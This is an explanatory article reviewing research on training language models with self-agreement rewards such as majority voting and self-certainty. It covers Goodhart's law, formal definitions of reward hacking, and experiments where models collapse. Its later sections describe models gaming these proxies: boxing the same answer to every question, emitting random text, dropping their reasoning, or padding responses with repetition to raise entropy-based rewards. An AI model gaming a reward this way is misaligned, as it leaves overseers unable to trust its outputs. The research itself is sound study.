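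Suppose that three responses of equal length have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that βn = 1. Squaring and rescaling these probabilities gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Even without a vote count, the most likely response gains probability, and the least likely one loses the largest fraction of its own.

This derivation does not cover Intuitor's self-certainty score. He et al. acknowledge that an unlikely response can score as high as a likely one, because the score does not depend on which tokens the model sampled. They still expect training on this score to make the policy more decisive, but they give an intuitive argument rather than a proof.

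### Keeping the reference model fixed

The theorem assumes that the reference model is replaced at every update. Many training recipes instead keep the original model as the reference throughout, which changes the mathematics.

With a fixed reference, the optimal odds of the majority answer are e^(1/β) times its original odds. If β is 1 and the answer starts with a probability of 0.40, its optimal probability is 0.64. The next vote selects the same answer, so the objective and its optimum stay the same. The policy becomes sharper, but the KL penalty keeps it from becoming certain.

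That limit depends heavily on β, as the next table shows for the same starting probability of 0.40.

| β | Multiplier for the odds, e^(1/β) | Optimal probability with a fixed reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.64 |
| 0.384 | 13.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | 0.99993 |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³⁴ | indistinguishable from 1 |

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* uses a penalty coefficient of 0.001. With that coefficient, raising the majority answer's probability from 0.40 to 1 adds a penalty of at least 0.001 × ln(1/0.40), or about 0.0009, and increases the expected reward by 0.6. Even an answer that began with a probability of one in a million would end up almost certain if it kept winning the vote. The theorem's conclusion therefore still holds with a fixed reference at the settings used in practice, although its proof does not cover that case. The CoVo runs used an even smaller coefficient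 of 0.0001, so it was reasonable to treat the penalty as negligible there.

### Training on one problem at a time

If training only amplifies a model's existing preferences, it should rarely turn a wrong answer into a right one on the same problem. He et al. tested this on 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each problem for 100 passes, with eight rollouts per pass, using average log-probability as the reward rather than a vote. They tracked whether the model was right under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token.

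The model's answer went from wrong to right on two of the 25 problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it had started with. With so few problems, the true rate of changes in correctness could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

The two problems that went from wrong to right are compatible with sharpening. Greedy decoding gave the wrong answer at first, but the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct. Choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't always produce the most likely complete response, so greedy decoding can give a wrong answer even when the model's most likely complete response is correct. On the problem that went from right to wrong, the highest-reward rollout alternated between correct and incorrect.

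A net gain of one problem in 25 is not directly comparable to SRT's doubling of accuracy, because SRT's figures average over sampled rollouts. If a model raises its success rate on a problem from 60% to 100%, its average on that problem rises by 40 points, even if greedy decoding already solved it. Zhang and colleagues evaluated their models at temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding. This may partly explain why their gains were only a few points.

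### Gains that spread to other problems

Zuo and colleagues found that models trained with TTRL could exceed the majority-vote accuracy of the models they started from. Something the model learns from one question must therefore carry over to others, because sharpening the answers to each question separately could only make the model certain of answers that were already the most common.

He and colleagues looked for such an effect by training on problems that the model mostly got wrong. They chose six on which the highest-reward rollout was usually incorrect, and again trained on each one separately. They then tested the model on two other problems. Under greedy decoding, it initially answered both incorrectly, but it got both right as training continued, even though the rewards were reinforcing errors.

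However, the two test problems were the same two that the model had started answering correctly when it trained on them directly. The model was already close to solving them, so a general increase in decisiveness might have been enough for it to get them right. The experiment shows that sharpening can transfer, but not how often.

A larger test supports the same conclusion. He et al. selected 32 DAPO problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and received more than 40% of 64 votes. They trained the model on all 32 with a majority-vote reward. In the first few steps, one or two of the votes occasionally matched the correct answer. After 100 steps none did, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved.

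The voting argument cannot explain this result, because the improvement came from labels that were almost all wrong. The model may have become more decisive on other questions where it already leaned towards the right answer, as He and colleagues suggest. Or it may have learned something more superficial, such as a tidier way of presenting its answers.

### Are the gains specific to certain models?

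*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of the improvement depends on the reward being right. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, including some unrelated to correctness, and measured the change in accuracy on MATH-500.

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
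| Random | 21.4 |
| Presence of an answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The majority vote beat random rewards by only 5.7 points, so most of the gain from voting on this model and benchmark isn't evidence that the votes were accurate. SRT doubled accuracy and TTRL got its AIME 2024 result with the same model, so both results are weak evidence for the voting argument.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to this model's habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. The model is more accurate when it writes code. About 65% of its responses contained code before training, and more than 90% did afterwards, even with spurious rewards. The training seems to have brought out a useful habit the model already had. Spurious rewards mostly failed to help models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families, which lack this habit.

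Random rewards can raise accuracy even though their advantages average out to zero. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can change a token's probability relative to its old value. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024 before clipping stops further increases. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so it never takes effect. Clipping therefore restricts increases more for unlikely tokens than for likely ones, and random rewards end up favouring what the model already tends to write. When the researchers removed clipping, the gains from random rewards disappeared.

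Random rewards with clipping therefore also sharpen the policy. These results support He and colleagues' account of what training does to the policy, and they undermine the simpler explanation that accuracy rises because most pseudo-labels are correct.

Memorisation is another possible factor. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of MATH-500 questions, it reproduced the rest word for word in more than half of cases. On newly generated arithmetic problems that could not have appeared in its training data, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement. These results cast doubt on MATH-500 gains for Qwen2.5 models in particular. Memorisation is less of a problem for AIME 2025, one of the three tests in the SRT experiments, because that competition took place after the release of Qwen2.5-Math.

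Learning the answer format could also produce an early rise, since a checker marks a correct solution wrong if it can't find the final answer. According to He and colleagues, *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) links the early gains to output format and the later decline to the loss of transitional words that support reasoning. He and colleagues object that base models start with higher entropy than fine-tuned ones yet perform worse and fail sooner, so high entropy can't be what makes reasoning succeed. This objection challenges the explanation of the decline but not the explanation of the early gains. Base models have more to learn about format than models already fine-tuned on worked answers.

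Tests on other model families help separate these explanations. He et al. trained two versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with majority-vote rewards. The base version failed within 40 steps, while a version fine-tuned on instructions improved for a while before failing. In experiments by Zhang et al., TTRL raised Llama3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.0% to 51.0%. Neither Qwen's coding habit nor its memory of the benchmark can explain that gain. Format may explain some of it, since adding worked examples to the prompt raised the model's accuracy by 1.2 points before TTRL training.

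To test the parts of CoVo, Zhang and colleagues trained the same Llama model with only the curiosity bonus, which favours reasoning steps the model finds improbable. Accuracy fell from 47.0% to 46.2% on MATH-500 and from 75.8% to 69.5% on GSM8K. Therefore, not every reward helps this model when it is trained on mathematics problems, and pushing it away from its preferred responses lowers its accuracy. But the researchers did not train it with random rewards, so the experiment can't show how much of TTRL's four-point gain depended on the content of the votes.

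## Why would optimising self-agreement be expected to fail?

Sharpening can raise accuracy without access to correct answers, but it reinforces the model's most likely answer whether that answer is right or wrong. This is one reason to expect problems if training continues. Other reasons come from older research on proxy rewards in general and from properties specific to agreement.

The older research starts with Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Consistency rewards rely on the regularity that answers a model's rollouts agree on are usually correct, and training the model to agree with itself puts pressure on that regularity.

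### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a proxy contains noise. Selecting the cases with the highest proxy values also selects cases where the noise happened to be large. For example, if a developer keeps only the questions with the strongest agreement, some of them will be questions that the model consistently gets wrong, so agreement will overstate accuracy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for a simple case where the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed. If both have a mean of zero, then

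expected goal = proxy × Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise)).

With equal variances, each extra point on the proxy raises the goal by half a point. Optimisation improves the goal less than it improves the proxy, but it never does harm, so regressional Goodhart can't explain a fall in accuracy.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system into conditions where the old relationship between a measure and its goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for. Researchers first saw the link between agreement and correctness in models not trained to agree, whose votes ranged from close to nearly unanimous. If training makes every vote unanimous, agreement can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than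 regressional ones, because behaviour changes sharply and often without warning.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades by altering them, without teaching the students anything. Before a model is trained for self-agreement, its rollouts often agree because it can solve the problem, so different chains of reasoning lead to the same answer. A policy-gradient update can increase agreement just by making the majority's final answer more probable, without improving the reasoning. Self-consistency decoding avoids this problem because it doesn't change the model, so agreement remains as informative as it was.

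A consistency reward can fail even if the model has no goal of exploiting it. The update acts directly on the model's probabilities, so the model doesn't need to know that a vote takes place. Adversarial Goodhart, by contrast, requires an agent that exploits the metric for its own goals, as in the story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect the bounty that the authorities paid for dead ones.

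Extremal and causal Goodhart therefore best explain a fall in accuracy. Regressional Goodhart also applies, but it predicts only that accuracy will be lower than agreement suggests.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, where further optimisation of a proxy is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. It proves that the outcome depends on how often the proxy is wrong by a very large amount. This result has limited relevance to agreement, because agreement and accuracy both lie between 0 and 1 and can't differ by more than 1. If accuracy falls, the cause is more likely to be a change in how the two are related than a few enormous errors.

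### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a policy optimises a learned proxy. Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer, and use its scores as the reward for another model. Collecting enough human judgements to track the true reward would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

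As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The starting policy has a score of 0. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is about 7.4 nats. It returns to 0 at about 55 nats, and beyond that point the policy is worse than it was before training.

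The researchers also tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The curve for this method was d(α − βd). They chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Larger proxy models had a lower β, so the gold score declined more slowly. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers caution that this may depend on their settings. They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, because the policy's responses became less and less like those the proxy was trained on.

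*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

However, the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments stayed fixed while the policy changed, whereas a majority vote changes with the policy. The paper predicts that if developers split training into k stages and train a new reward model on fresh human judgements for each one, the final gold score will increase by βd ln k, provided α and β stay the same throughout. This gain depends on outside information about which answers are correct. A majority vote gets new labels at every update, but they come from the policy, so they add no such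 information.

### When is a proxy hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimising a proxy could make a policy worse. Let J(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In their example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the proxy rewards only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores higher than one that cleans the other two rooms, although it does less of what its owner wants, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if each policy either always or never cleans a given room.

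Their main theorem shows that unhackable proxies are very rare once policies can choose actions at random. In any set of policies that includes some policy together with all of its close neighbours, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

The proof relies on each action having a fixed reward. The value of a policy is then the sum of these rewards, each weighted by how often the policy takes that action. For a question with three possible answers, each policy is a point in a triangle, and each corner is a policy that always gives the same answer. If we plot each policy's value as a height above the triangle, a fixed reward gives a flat surface, which may be tilted. If the surfaces for two rewards tilt in different directions, some policy is better than another under the first reward but worse under the second.

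A majority-vote reward doesn't meet this condition. For the question "What is 8 − 2 × 3?", the answer 18 earns 0 when the most common answer is 2, but 1 when the most common answer is 18. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, but the definition still does, and two policies are enough to show that agreement is hackable. The first answers 2 with probability 0.6 and 18 with probability 0.4, so its accuracy is 0.6 and two of its rollouts agree 52% of the time. The second always answers 18, so its accuracy is 0 and its rollouts always agree.

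The theorem does apply if the trainer computes the pseudo-labels once and keeps them. The reward is then hackable unless every label is correct, in which case it is identical to one from an answer key. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* tested fixed labels taken from the model's majority votes before training. Training was much more stable than with SRT and reached similar accuracy, even though some of the labels were almost certainly wrong. Hackability alone therefore can't explain collapse, and recomputing the labels from a changing policy seems to contribute.

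Skalse and colleagues also caution that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking". For example, their definition counts a reward for washing dishes as hackable if the robot could neglect the dishes and solve climate change instead, which would earn low proxy reward and high true reward. But training the robot to wash dishes is very unlikely to produce that policy.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes defining hackability relative to a base policy, such as the model before training. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and it is hackable if optimising it fully leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. Whether agreement is hackable under this definition depends on which optimum training reaches. Suppose the correct answer is 2 and the base policy gives it with probability 0.6. Always answering 2 and always answering 18 both give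 perfect agreement, but the first raises accuracy to 1 and the second lowers it to 0.

### Agreement doesn't depend on which answer is correct

The probability that two independent rollouts agree is the sum of the squared answer probabilities. If three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they agree with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. The next table shows how agreement and accuracy vary for the arithmetic question when the model sometimes gives a third answer, 6.

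| Probability of 2 (correct) | Probability of 18 | Probability of 6 | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Swapping the probabilities of the answers 2 and 18 changes accuracy but not agreement. Above the triangle of policies, agreement forms a bowl, lowest in the centre and equally high at all three corners, so its shape doesn't show which corner is the correct answer. Vote counts don't identify the correct answer either, as the earlier examples showed, and neither does entropy, which is 1.03 nats for probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in any order.

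For a single question, therefore, only the model's initial answer probabilities can favour the correct answer. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses how training changes those probabilities when the reward for an answer is the probability that another rollout gives the same one. If three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their expected rewards are also 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the average reward is 0.38. Subtracting the average gives advantages of +0.12, −0.08 and −0.18.

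These advantages increase the gap between the leading answer and the rest. In one version of the policy gradient, the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities grows at a rate equal to the difference between those probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3, the logarithm starts growing at a rate of 0.2, and it grows faster as the gap widens. Hwang and Hwang prove that, from almost every starting distribution, the answer that was most likely at the start comes to dominate, even if the objective includes a weak pull towards equal probabilities.

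The exceptions are ties. *Co-RL* (2026) proves that when a majority-vote reward chooses between two answers, an even split is an unstable equilibrium. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, gives a formula for votes of three rollouts. If one of two answers has probability p, the average update changes its log-odds in proportion to

p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

This is 0 when the probability p of the correct answer is 0.5, +0.048 when p is 0.6 and −0.048 when p is 0.4. A model that starts out even slightly favouring one answer therefore becomes certain of it on average, whether or not it is correct.

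Chance can still turn a vote against the leading answer, but rarely when the lead is large. *SIMIT* (2026) derives a lower bound on the probability that the initial leader wins a strict majority in every round, assuming that each update reaches its optimum. If an answer starts with a probability of 0.7 and each vote has 64 rollouts, its chance of winning all of the first 50 rounds is at least about 97%. Chance is therefore unlikely to correct a clear but wrong majority.

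GRPO also penalises each dissenting rollout more as agreement grows, according to *JURY-RL* (2026). If a share v of rollouts supports the majority answer, each supporter has an advantage of √((1 − v)/v) and each dissenter −√(v/(1 − v)). Each dissenter's advantage was −1.29 in the earlier example with five supporters out of eight, but it is −5.57 with 31 supporters out of 32. If the lone dissenter is correct, the update strongly discourages the correct answer.

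### One response to every prompt

The number of useless solutions grows quickly with the number of questions. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* notes that a policy can earn the maximum SRT reward by giving the same response to every prompt. The vote only compares answers to the same question, so it can't penalise a model for ignoring what the question asks. If the reward came from an answer key instead, and a test had ten equally common correct answers, a model that always gave one of them would earn only 10% of the available reward.

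Giving every question the same answer maximises a reward for self-agreement, but so do many other policies. Suppose 100 questions share ten possible answers. A model earns the maximum reward if it always repeats its answer to each question, whichever answer it picks, so there are 10¹⁰⁰ such policies. Ten of them give one answer to all the questions, and one is correct on every question. The reward doesn't favour those ten over the correct one, so their being optimal doesn't show that training will find them.

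The paper's argument therefore also depends on its claim that training can be expected to reach the constant response, especially when this is easier than learning to solve the problems. That is plausible for a neural network, because one change to its parameters can make the same answer more likely on many questions at once, whereas solving each problem takes a different calculation. Changes that affect many questions at once can also help, as in He and colleagues' experiment where training on almost entirely wrong labels raised accuracy on other problems.

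### Older systems with similar objectives

The argument that agreement rewards will fail has three premises: a useless solution earns the maximum reward, training can reach it, and nothing else steers training away from it. Several systems that predate reasoning models also had objectives with useless solutions, and they show that the existence of such a solution is a poor predictor of whether training will fail.

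Karl Friston's free-energy principle describes living things as minimising surprise by avoiding sensations that are improbable under their internal model. Critics objected that such an agent should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing there would surprise it. In 2012, Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied that surprise depends on what the agent expects, so an animal that expects to eat would find growing hunger in a dark room very surprising.

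This reply works only if the animal's other expectations, which conflict with the useless solution, are hard to change. An agent that could freely revise them might come to expect darkness and hunger, and would then no longer find the room surprising. Majority voting is closer to this kind of agent, because its pseudo-labels change with the policy. A KL penalty that compares the policy with the original model can act as a fixed expectation, but at the typical strengths described earlier it is too weak to keep a model from becoming certain.

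**Hidden information in CycleGAN.** Jun-Yan Zhu and colleagues introduced CycleGAN in 2017. It trains two networks to translate between two kinds of images, such as aerial photographs and maps, without matched examples. Its cycle-consistency loss requires that translating a photograph into a map and back reproduce the photograph. The networks could satisfy this by leaving every image unchanged. To discourage this, CycleGAN also trains discriminators, networks that learn to distinguish translated images from real ones.

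The discriminators ruled out unchanged images but left another way to satisfy the loss. Later in 2017, Casey Chu, Andrey Zhmoginov and Mark Sandler found that the reconstructed photographs included details, such as features on roofs, that were not visible in the maps. The first network had encoded these details in the map as a faint pattern that the second network could read. Small disturbances to the map damaged the reconstruction. So even when an opposing term blocks the most obvious useless solution, training can find a less obvious one.

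**Class collapse in test-time adaptation.** Test-time adaptation is the closest precedent for certainty rewards in language models. Dequan Wang, Evan Shelhamer and colleagues introduced Tent in 2021 to adapt image classifiers to new conditions, such as blurred or noisy photographs. Tent adjusts a small number of the classifier's parameters to reduce the entropy of its predictions on unlabelled test images. This often lowered the error rate, but a classifier can also reach zero entropy by assigning every image to the same class with complete certainty.

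In 2023, Shuaicheng Niu and colleagues showed that Tent can do this, for example when images arrive one at a time or when the mix of classes changes. The same year, Ori Press and colleagues tested adaptation methods on longer streams of images. All but one of the leading methods eventually performed worse than a classifier that had not adapted. Resetting the classifier to its original state at regular intervals worked as well as or better than those methods. The objective did too little to prevent the useless solution, and longer training made the classifier more likely to reach it.

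Xinlei Chen and Kaiming He introduced SimSiam in 2021 to learn representations of images without labels. It creates two altered versions of an image, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains a network to give them similar representations. A network that gave every image the same representation would satisfy this objective perfectly.

Yet SimSiam does not normally collapse, even though the useless solution exists. One version passes through a small extra network, the predictor, which is trained to match the representation of the other version. Parameter updates treat that other representation as a fixed target, a technique known as stop-gradient. After 100 passes through the ImageNet dataset, a simple classifier using SimSiam's representations was 67.7% accurate. When Chen and He removed the stop-gradient, the loss quickly reached its minimum and accuracy was 0.1%,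 the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes.

Stop-gradient alone would not prevent collapse when training on a majority vote, because the trainer already treats the pseudo-label as fixed during each update and computes a new one afterwards. SimSiam also needs its predictor, and removing it led to collapse even with stop-gradient.

### Which premises carry the prediction?

SimSiam's objective allows a useless solution, but its updates don't normally lead there. A useless maximum is therefore not enough to predict failure, and the argument depends mostly on the other two premises. The premise that training can reach a useless maximum has strong support for a single question. The results of Hwang and Hwang, *Co-RL* and Ding all show that the average update moves the policy towards certainty in its leading answer, whatever that answer is.

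Depending on the recipe, something else may oppose this movement, but weak opposition may only change where training ends. Hwang and Hwang calculate this for an objective that pulls all answers towards equal probability with strength c. With ten possible answers and a c of 0.05, the leading answer still ends with a probability of about 0.95. Nearly every starting point leads to a policy dominated by one answer when c is below 0.1, and none does when c is above about 0.28. Between these values, the result depends on how strong the leading answer is at the start. Because the pull treats all answers alike, it can stop a correct minority answer from disappearing but can't make it the majority.

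This argument supports a firm prediction about certainty but a much weaker one about accuracy. Sharpening alone would lower average accuracy if the model's most likely answers were mostly wrong, but in the earlier ten-question example accuracy rose and then stayed level. Predicting that accuracy will rise and then fall, or that the model will end up giving the same answer to every question, requires the further premise that training on some questions eventually damages the answers to others. Neither the sum of squares nor the existence of an optimal constant response establishes this premise. It is a serious possibility, however, because in test-time adaptation, training on a stream of images led classifiers to give the same answer to all of them.

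## What do language models do when training continues?

Accuracy fell in most experiments that ran long enough, although theory alone doesn't establish that it will. How it fell depended on the reward. Some models gave one answer to every question, while others stopped writing out their reasoning or filled their responses with repeated text.

### Random text and a boxed 1

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* followed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's SRT run on DAPO past its peak at 400 to 600 steps. Accuracy then collapsed on all three competition tests. At about the same step, the majority-vote reward jumped towards its maximum and the KL divergence from the original model rose sharply.

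After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every prompt with incoherent text and a final answer of 1. One question asked how many perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5 (there are eight). Before training, the model worked out that the squares run up to 44² and began checking which were divisible by 5. After training, its whole response was the word "espionage", a dash and a 1 in the box that marks the final answer. Its response to another problem was a row of slashes and a boxed 1.

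Random text before the answer doesn't lower a majority-vote reward. Once every rollout ends with the answer 1, only the KL penalty still favours readable text, and in this run it was too weak to prevent the drift. The paper doesn't explain why the text became random rather than staying the same.

On DAPO's 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked between 37% and 55% of the way through the first pass, before the model had seen any problem twice, and then began to collapse. Each step used 16 problems, so a full pass takes about 1,087 steps. On the easier MATH problems, accuracy collapsed only after more than two passes, or about 1,500 steps. Accuracy did not collapse in a run of ten passes over the 919 AIME problems, but that run lasted only about 570 steps.

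### Correct reasoning and a boxed 0

The Qwen2.5-3B model that answered 0 to the questions about sucrose and the wheel failed differently, because it still reasoned correctly. The wheel's driving torque is τ₀ and its resisting torque is kω, where ω is its speed, so it stops accelerating when its speed reaches τ₀/k. The model derived this expression before answering 0.

In this experiment, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* used 1,024 problems from physics, chemistry and biology. The researchers kept only problems that the model solved at least once but not every time in 16 attempts before training, so that it could learn from each one. Each label was the majority answer among 16 rollouts, eight of which were used in the update. Training on these labels raised accuracy at first, but performance collapsed after about 500 steps, well before the model produced the two responses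 at step 846.

The paper describes the model as answering 0 regardless of the problem, but it shows only these two examples. The main text describes the collapse on science problems in Qwen2.5-3B, while an appendix describes one in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Either both models collapsed or one of the names is a mistake.

A checker that reads only the boxed answer would mark both the science responses that box 0 and the SRT model's random text as wrong. But a reader could still find the correct results in the reasoning of the science responses, which isn't possible with the SRT model's text. A fall in measured accuracy can therefore overstate how much ability a model has lost.

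### Five rewards on the same model

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems with five different rewards: majority vote, self-certainty, negative token entropy, average log-probability and whole-sequence probability. Each step normally used 64 problems with eight rollouts each, so a full pass took about 270 steps. They tuned four settings separately for each reward:

- the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the rollouts are
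- the number of rollouts per problem
- the KL penalty
- the mini-batch size, which is the number of problems behind each parameter update.

With a majority vote, the familiar early gains came first. The vote reward then kept rising while both reward accuracy and test accuracy fell.

More rollouts made this decline worse, though they should have helped if sampling errors in the vote had caused it. With 32 rollouts per problem, the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16, within 220. With eight or fewer, training remained stable for the full pass. He et al. suggest that a larger vote strengthens the majority signal, citing the factor e^(1/β) by which an optimal update multiplies the majority's odds. But that factor doesn't depend on the number of rollouts.

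A simpler explanation is that larger groups are less often unanimous, and a unanimous group produces no update. If each rollout gives the leading answer with probability 0.95, eight rollouts all agree 66% of the time, but 32 rollouts all agree only 19%. Training with 32 rollouts therefore keeps increasing the model's certainty on many questions where a group of eight would produce no update.

Reducing the mini-batch size from 64 to 1 led to collapse within 20 steps. He et al. attribute this to stale rewards, because the trainer samples and scores all of a step's rollouts before the step's first update changes the policy. But the smaller mini-batch also means 64 updates per step instead of one, or 1,280 updates in 20 steps. Both staleness and the extra updates may have contributed to the collapse.

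When He and colleagues combined the settings that had proved most stable, training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. They report the same figure in the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They conclude that collapse is inevitable and that the settings only affect when it happens.

Their results for self-certainty don't fully support this conclusion. With that reward, the model neither collapsed nor improved much at any number of rollouts they tried. They name it as the exception to their finding that a KL penalty doesn't prevent collapse. A safer conclusion is that, on this model, the rewards that substantially raised accuracy later lowered it.

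### How the formulas shape the failures

**Responses can become very short.** Whole-sequence probability shrinks as a response gets longer, whether or not the extra tokens help solve the problem. A response of 100 tokens would need an average probability of almost 0.99 per token to match a response of 10 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each. Reasoning usually involves some uncertain choices of words and steps, so the easiest way to raise this reward is to leave the reasoning out. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the model grew more confident and its responses became too brief.

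**Repetition.** Negative token entropy and average log-probability avoid this problem by averaging over tokens, but an average improves whenever the model adds tokens that are easier to predict than the rest. Suppose a response has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 nats. If the model then repeats a phrase for another 300 tokens, at 0.01 nats each, the average falls to

(100 × 0.5 + 300 × 0.01) / 400 = 0.13 nats.

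The reward rises from −0.50 to −0.13, although the model is just as uncertain about the original 100 tokens as before. Repeated text is effective at raising the reward because language models predict another copy of a phrase with high confidence once it has appeared several times. He and colleagues found that the model padded its responses with repetitive text under both rewards.

As they suggest, averaging the log-probability would probably reduce the bias towards short responses, but average log-probability is one of the two rewards that led to repetition in the same comparison. Dividing by length replaces the incentive to stop early with an incentive to keep going.

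A majority-vote reward gives 1 to any response that ends in the majority answer, whether the response is short, repetitive or careful, so it doesn't directly favour shortness or repetition. In He and colleagues' comparison, accuracy declined more slowly with this reward and with self-certainty than with the other three rewards, and neither led to collapse within one pass through the training data.

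The slow decline with self-certainty is harder to explain. He and colleagues consider this reward less aggressive because it measures how far each token distribution is from uniform, rather than rewarding probable responses directly. But self-certainty is also an average over tokens, so predictable padding could raise it too. The slow decline may not be general, either. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, training with self-certainty collapsed in every setting. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty but remained stable with majority voting. That study used the same training settings for both rewards, whereas He and colleagues tuned each one separately.

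### Reward hacking, overfitting and instability

Test accuracy can fall for reasons other than reward hacking. The model may have overfitted, meaning it learned its training problems too specifically and does worse on new ones. Or the updates may have been so large or noisy that they damaged the model. The trainer can usually tell these cases apart by comparing the proxy reward with accuracy on both the training problems and new problems.

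| Case | Proxy reward | Accuracy on training problems | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful training | rises | rises | rises |
| Overfitting | rises | rises | stalls or falls |
| Instability | falls or fluctuates | falls | falls |
| Reward hacking | rises | falls | falls |

Overfitting can't easily explain the SRT collapse, because accuracy peaked before the model had seen any problem twice. The boxed-0 model had more opportunity to overfit, since 846 steps of 64 problems each amount to about 53 passes through its 1,024 problems. But the two wrong answers came from training rollouts, and a model that had memorised correct solutions would have answered those questions correctly.

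Instability probably doesn't explain most of these results either. The SRT run and He and colleagues' majority-vote run each had a counterpart that used the same model and problems but rewarded correct answers, and neither counterpart collapsed. Instability is harder to rule out for the very early collapse with a mini-batch of 1, because such small updates are noisy. It is also harder to rule out for the self-certainty collapses in the April 2026 study, which the paper describes as a breakdown of training, whereas it reports a sharp rise in reward for majority voting.

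Wrong labels alone don't seem to cause collapse. In another experiment in the April 2026 study, the researchers replaced some correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answers and kept the labels fixed during training. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when up to 70% of the labels were wrong. But a general-purpose Qwen model collapsed on science problems when trained with a majority vote, whose labels change as the model changes. The comparison is rough because the fixed-label runs used 2,048 problems instead of 1,024, but it agrees with the SRT researchers' finding that fixed pseudo-labels made training more stable.

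Reward accuracy is especially useful for detecting agreement on wrong answers. On a question where the majority is wrong, it equals

1 − v − c

where v is the share of rollouts that give the majority answer and c is the share that give the correct one. If instability makes a model give scattered wrong answers, v and c are both small and reward accuracy is close to 1. If all the rollouts agree on one wrong answer, v is 1 and reward accuracy is 0. It can therefore approach zero across a whole dataset only if the model is nearly unanimous and nearly always wrong. He and colleagues define the collapse step as the point where reward accuracy drops below 1%, so for majority voting their definition captures reward hacking and excludes a simple breakdown into random answers.

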